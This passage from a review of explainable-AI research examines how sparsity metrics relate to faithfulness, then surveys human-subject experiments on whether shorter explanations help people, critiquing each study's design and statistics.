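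A dense map's score may be mostly noise. In the tutorial, the correlations for 20 Integrated Gradients explanations average −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 100 groups per image, unrelated attributions and output changes would produce about the same spread by chance. The tutorial only demonstrates the software, but someone who copied its settings could easily mistake such noise for a difference between methods. All 20 explanations pass one faithfulness test called monotonicity, while their scores on another test with the same name range from −0.66 to 0.92.

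Quantus also includes a test that uses entropy to check whether an explanation depends on the model. It randomizes the network's weights and measures how much the explanation's entropy rises. The arbitrary one-pixel map fails, as it should, because its entropy stays at 0. But the correct explanation of the model that averages a hundred features also fails, because its attributions are already equal and their entropy can't rise any further. The test assumes that the trained model's explanations are reasonably sparse, which is part of what a study of sparsity and faithfulness needs to find out.

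These benchmarks do not support a general rule that sparser methods are less faithful. They also do not show that an explanation can be shortened without losing faithfulness, because comprehensiveness, sufficiency and ROAD use only the ranking of the features, not the sizes of their attributions. Cutting an attribution vector to its top 30% of features cannot change its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores at 30%, however much attribution the cut removes.

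The model that averages a hundred features, all equal to 1, shows how large that hidden loss can be. Keeping 30 of the equal attributions and setting the rest to zero raises the Gini index from 0 to 0.7, but comprehensiveness at 30% stays at 0.3 and sufficiency at 0.7. Infidelity does reflect the loss, because it depends on the sizes of the attributions. If each feature has an even chance of being reset to 0, the full vector predicts every change in output exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The shortened vector underestimates the change by 0.35 on average and has an infidelity of 0.12.

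## Experiments on whether people do better with shorter explanations

Using sparsity to judge explanations rests on the assumption that people do better with shorter ones, but sparsity is computed without testing people. Experiments partly support the assumption, since people tend to prefer explanations with fewer causes, and they read short ones faster. There is much less evidence that brevity helps them decide when to follow a model or notice its mistakes.

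### The preference for fewer causes

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to explain a fictional alien's two symptoms by either one disease that caused both or two diseases that caused one each. When the students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation. This preference could simply be good reasoning about probability, because having one disease is more likely than having two if all three are equally common.

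In a second experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Fewer students chose the single disease as it became less likely, but over a third still chose it when the pair of diseases was ten times as likely. As a group, they behaved as if the simpler explanation started with odds of about four to one in its favour.

The students had to calculate how many aliens had both diseases, and this affected their choices. In one version, 50 aliens had the single disease and about 73 had the other two together. Of the students who had to calculate the second number, 61% chose the single disease, compared with only 17% of those who were given it. When students were asked for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one, without being given the number, 46% chose the single disease, which was not significantly different from 61%.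 Many students seem to have relied on simplicity instead of doing the calculation, although 69% of those in the second experiment could do a similar one when asked.

The preference also affected memory. In a third experiment, students saw pictures of aliens with and without each disease and later estimated how common the diseases were. When the pair was twice as likely as the single disease, students who had chosen the single disease anyway estimated that 19% of aliens had it. The others estimated 8%, and the true figure was about 7%.

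People don't always prefer explanations with fewer causes. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults. The preference for fewer causes was strongest when one or two causes could explain two independent effects, as in the alien example. It was modest when the choice was between one cause and two jointly sufficient causes of a single effect, and it reversed under another causal structure. A prediction that depends on several features together is closer to the case of jointly sufficient causes, where the preference was modest.

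A more basic difference is that Lombrozo's students chose between rival explanations rather than deciding how much of one explanation to see. The single disease accounted for both symptoms, whereas a shortened feature attribution leaves out features that the model used.

### Longer rules and new concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how well people could use explanations of different lengths. The explanations were handwritten sets of if-then rules for recommending food or medicine to aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. There were three tasks:

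- choose a recommendation that follows from the rules (simulation)
- check whether a given recommendation follows from them (verification)
- decide whether changing one observation would change that answer (counterfactual)

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and kept 367, excluding most of the others because they failed the practice questions. They varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10 lines), the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5), the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5) and how often each condition appeared. The table shows the average effect of one more line, output term, new concept or appearance of a condition. Participants rated difficulty from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard).

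| Added to the explanation | Extra seconds, medicine / food | Rise in difficulty rating, medicine / food |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 1.2 / 1.0 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| One output term per line | 2.4 / 1.6 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
| One new concept | 6.0 / 5.9 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 / 0.9 | 0.06 / 0.07 |

Going from two lines to ten added 8 to 9 seconds to response time, while going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both settings. After correction for multiple tests, the reported p-values for lines and output terms were significant only for medicine, although the paper's text says food. Repetition had no significant effect.

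People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules used a named concept defined separately than when the rules contained the full condition, even though naming the concept made the rules shorter.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so harder explanations slowed them down instead of causing errors. Excluding people who failed the practice questions probably also made differences in accuracy harder to detect. Difficulty ratings mostly followed response time, but online workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so they had a reason to like short explanations regardless of how well they understood them.

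### Models with two or eight features

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested more of the things an explanation is supposed to help with. In total, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments, all eight feature values and the same predictions.

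In the first two experiments, people were best at guessing what the model would predict when it had two features and visible coefficients. People who saw the coefficients of an eight-feature model guessed worst, even compared with people who couldn't see the coefficients, and also made the least accurate price estimates. This is some of the best evidence for shorter explanations, although the researchers had not planned the comparisons that singled out the eight-feature display.

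Being able to predict the model didn't make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than its users, so they would have done better to accept its predictions. Yet those who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients deviated from the predictions as much as those who saw the eight-feature model without them. The third experiment measured advice-taking directly:

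weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $600,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and moves to $800,000 has a weight of 0.5. Again, the two groups did not differ significantly.

The model also made some large errors, such as greatly overpricing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because it added $350,000 per bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The number of features appeared to make little difference, so the researchers used only the two-feature model in the fourth experiment. In that experiment, warning participants that the apartment was unusual removed the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients. The disadvantage was also absent in the third experiment, where participants had estimated every price before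 seeing the model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment itself. If so, even two coefficients were enough to distract people, and warning them or asking them to make their own estimate first would be more promising than shortening the explanation further.

Lage and colleagues varied rules, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied whole models, but neither group varied attribution vectors. In both cases the short version was complete. The two-feature model, for example, used only two features. Cutting an eight-feature attribution down to two would hide six features that affected the prediction, and these experiments don't measure the harm that could do.

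### Varying how much people see

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to the question because it varies the features in a chart, though its charts explain a whole model instead of a single prediction. It starts from a generalized additive model, which has one curve per feature, then replaces some curves with straight lines, shown as bars, and drops the least useful features.

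In a first study, 305 people memorized charts with 4, 8 or 12 features. Assuming the researchers used natural logarithms, each extra bar increased reading time by about 5%, so 12 bars took about 50% longer than 4. A typical curved chart added about 14%, nearly as much as three bars. Counting features therefore misses much of the effort of reading a chart. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) follows up on this by relating perceived effort to properties such as the number of kinks in a curve.

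The main study compared a sparse linear model, a full additive model and a COGAM mixture of the two, with 398 participants. People read the sparse model and the mixture faster than the full model and remembered them better, the sparse model best of all. Self-reported mental effort did not differ significantly. When people could see the chart again and had to calculate how a change in one feature would alter a house price, they answered most accurately with the full model, followed by the mixture and then the sparse model. This was partly due to the format, because people could read the answer from a curve but had to do arithmetic with a bar.

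In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) varied the number of features in actual attributions. They showed 796 online workers bar charts explaining how two models had priced the same Airbnb listing, and asked them to pick the model that would be more accurate. The charts showed the top 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 features. The number of features had no detectable effect on whether people chose correctly (estimated coefficient 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06).

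This null result is weaker than it looks. If the coefficient is per feature, as seems likely, going from 1 feature to 19 could have multiplied the odds of a correct choice by anything from 0.6 to 2.9. The charts also helped little at any length. People chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP values and 54.8% with random numbers in their place. Since the attributions themselves improved performance so little, the choice of which ones to show can hardly matter much.

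With text, by contrast, people clearly did worse when too much was cut. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a selector to extract between 10% and 50% of the words in a film review. Online workers then used the extract to guess whether the full review was positive or negative. Because longer extracts contain more information, the researchers compared the selector's extracts with random ones of the same length. The table gives people's F1 scores on negative reviews.

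| Share of words shown | Selected words | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Across both kinds of review, accuracy with 10% of the words was 0.61 for selected words and 0.63 for random ones. The gap could be due to chance, but the selection gave no advantage. Shen and colleagues estimate that the benefit of more words starts to level off at around 40% of the review, which is longer than most rationales earlier researchers extracted from the same reviews. The experiment covered one dataset and one selector, and it didn't measure faithfulness.

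### Length and over-reliance

Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone and co-authors, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short or missing ones prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. More generally, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that in several experiments, explanations made people rely more on AI decisions whether or not the AI was right.

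In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how well people detect errors when given explanations written by a language model. They had 24 professionals judge GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning questions. Seven of the answers had a planted error in the conclusion. They divided the explanations, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length.

| Explanation length | Errors caught (95% interval) | Correct answers accepted |
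|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% |

Medium-length explanations did best, but the evidence that length was the reason is weak. Each question came with only one explanation, so the seven wrong answers averaged just over two per length group. One wrong answer in the medium-length group that was unusually easy to spot could account for much of the difference. A stronger test would show different people short and long explanations of the same wrong answer.

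*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) measured a different outcome, whether people chose the more sustainable of two recommended options. The difference in word count between the two explanations did not significantly predict the choice (odds ratio 1.24, 95% interval 0.84 to 1.84). This was a robustness check, since the experiment varied the content of the explanations, not their length as such. Both 2026 experiments also used written arguments, which can persuade in ways that a list of attributions cannot.

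### Is seven the limit?

Designers who cap the number of features often justify the cap by citing limits on working memory, especially psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in mind. Lage and colleagues point out that an item can be a chunk of information. Nine letters, for example, are easier to remember as three familiar abbreviations, so a limit of seven items need not be a limit of seven features.

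The limit also applies to what people hold in mind, while most explanations stay on the screen. A reader looking for the two largest bars in a chart of twenty doesn't need to remember the other eighteen, but someone adding up eight contributions has to keep a running total. This may be why people found the visible eight-feature model so hard to predict. The right number of features therefore depends on what people have to do with them.

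None of the experiments found a threshold at seven, but most were not designed to find one. Lage and colleagues tested 2, 5 and 10 lines and fitted a linear trend to the results, and Abdul and colleagues also assumed that log reading time rises steadily with each feature. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) studied explanations that describe an image by the objects and attributes it contains. Its human studies put the upper limit at 32 of these concepts, much higher than seven but well below the 112 to 1,197 that existing methods used.

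A limit on the number of features can also be too low. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) argues that the usual case for sparsity rests on intuition, sometimes with a loose appeal to memory research. It describes a series of studies on counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. People rated explanations that changed two or three features much higher than those that changed only one, so a method that always minimizes the number of changes would have given them the version they liked less.

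### Experts and lay users

Several researchers expect experts to want longer explanations. Subhash and colleagues contrasted a loan applicant with a scientist, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) contrasts lay users with practitioners and data scientists, and Abdul and colleagues contrast music listeners with doctors. The idea is reasonable, but neither of the last two papers tested it by giving the two groups explanations of different lengths.

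Most of the evidence on experts is about whether explanations help at all. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) compared how people, including professional alert processors, performed with and without SHAP values, and found no significant difference in effectiveness or mental efficiency. Large SHAP values did change how people reasoned, by drawing attention to features they would otherwise have ignored. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) studied increasingly detailed explanations in breast cancer care and concluded that concise, clear and relevant explanations had the most potential to reduce mental load. This suggests that brevity helps experts too, at least by reducing the effort required.

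Results for lay users may not apply to the general public either. Only 398 of the 1,858 people who attempted the main COGAM study passed its chart-reading test. Abdul and colleagues concluded that most lay users lack the skills to interpret such explanations, and suggested plain text as an alternative. Removing a few bars is unlikely to be enough for people who cannot read the chart.
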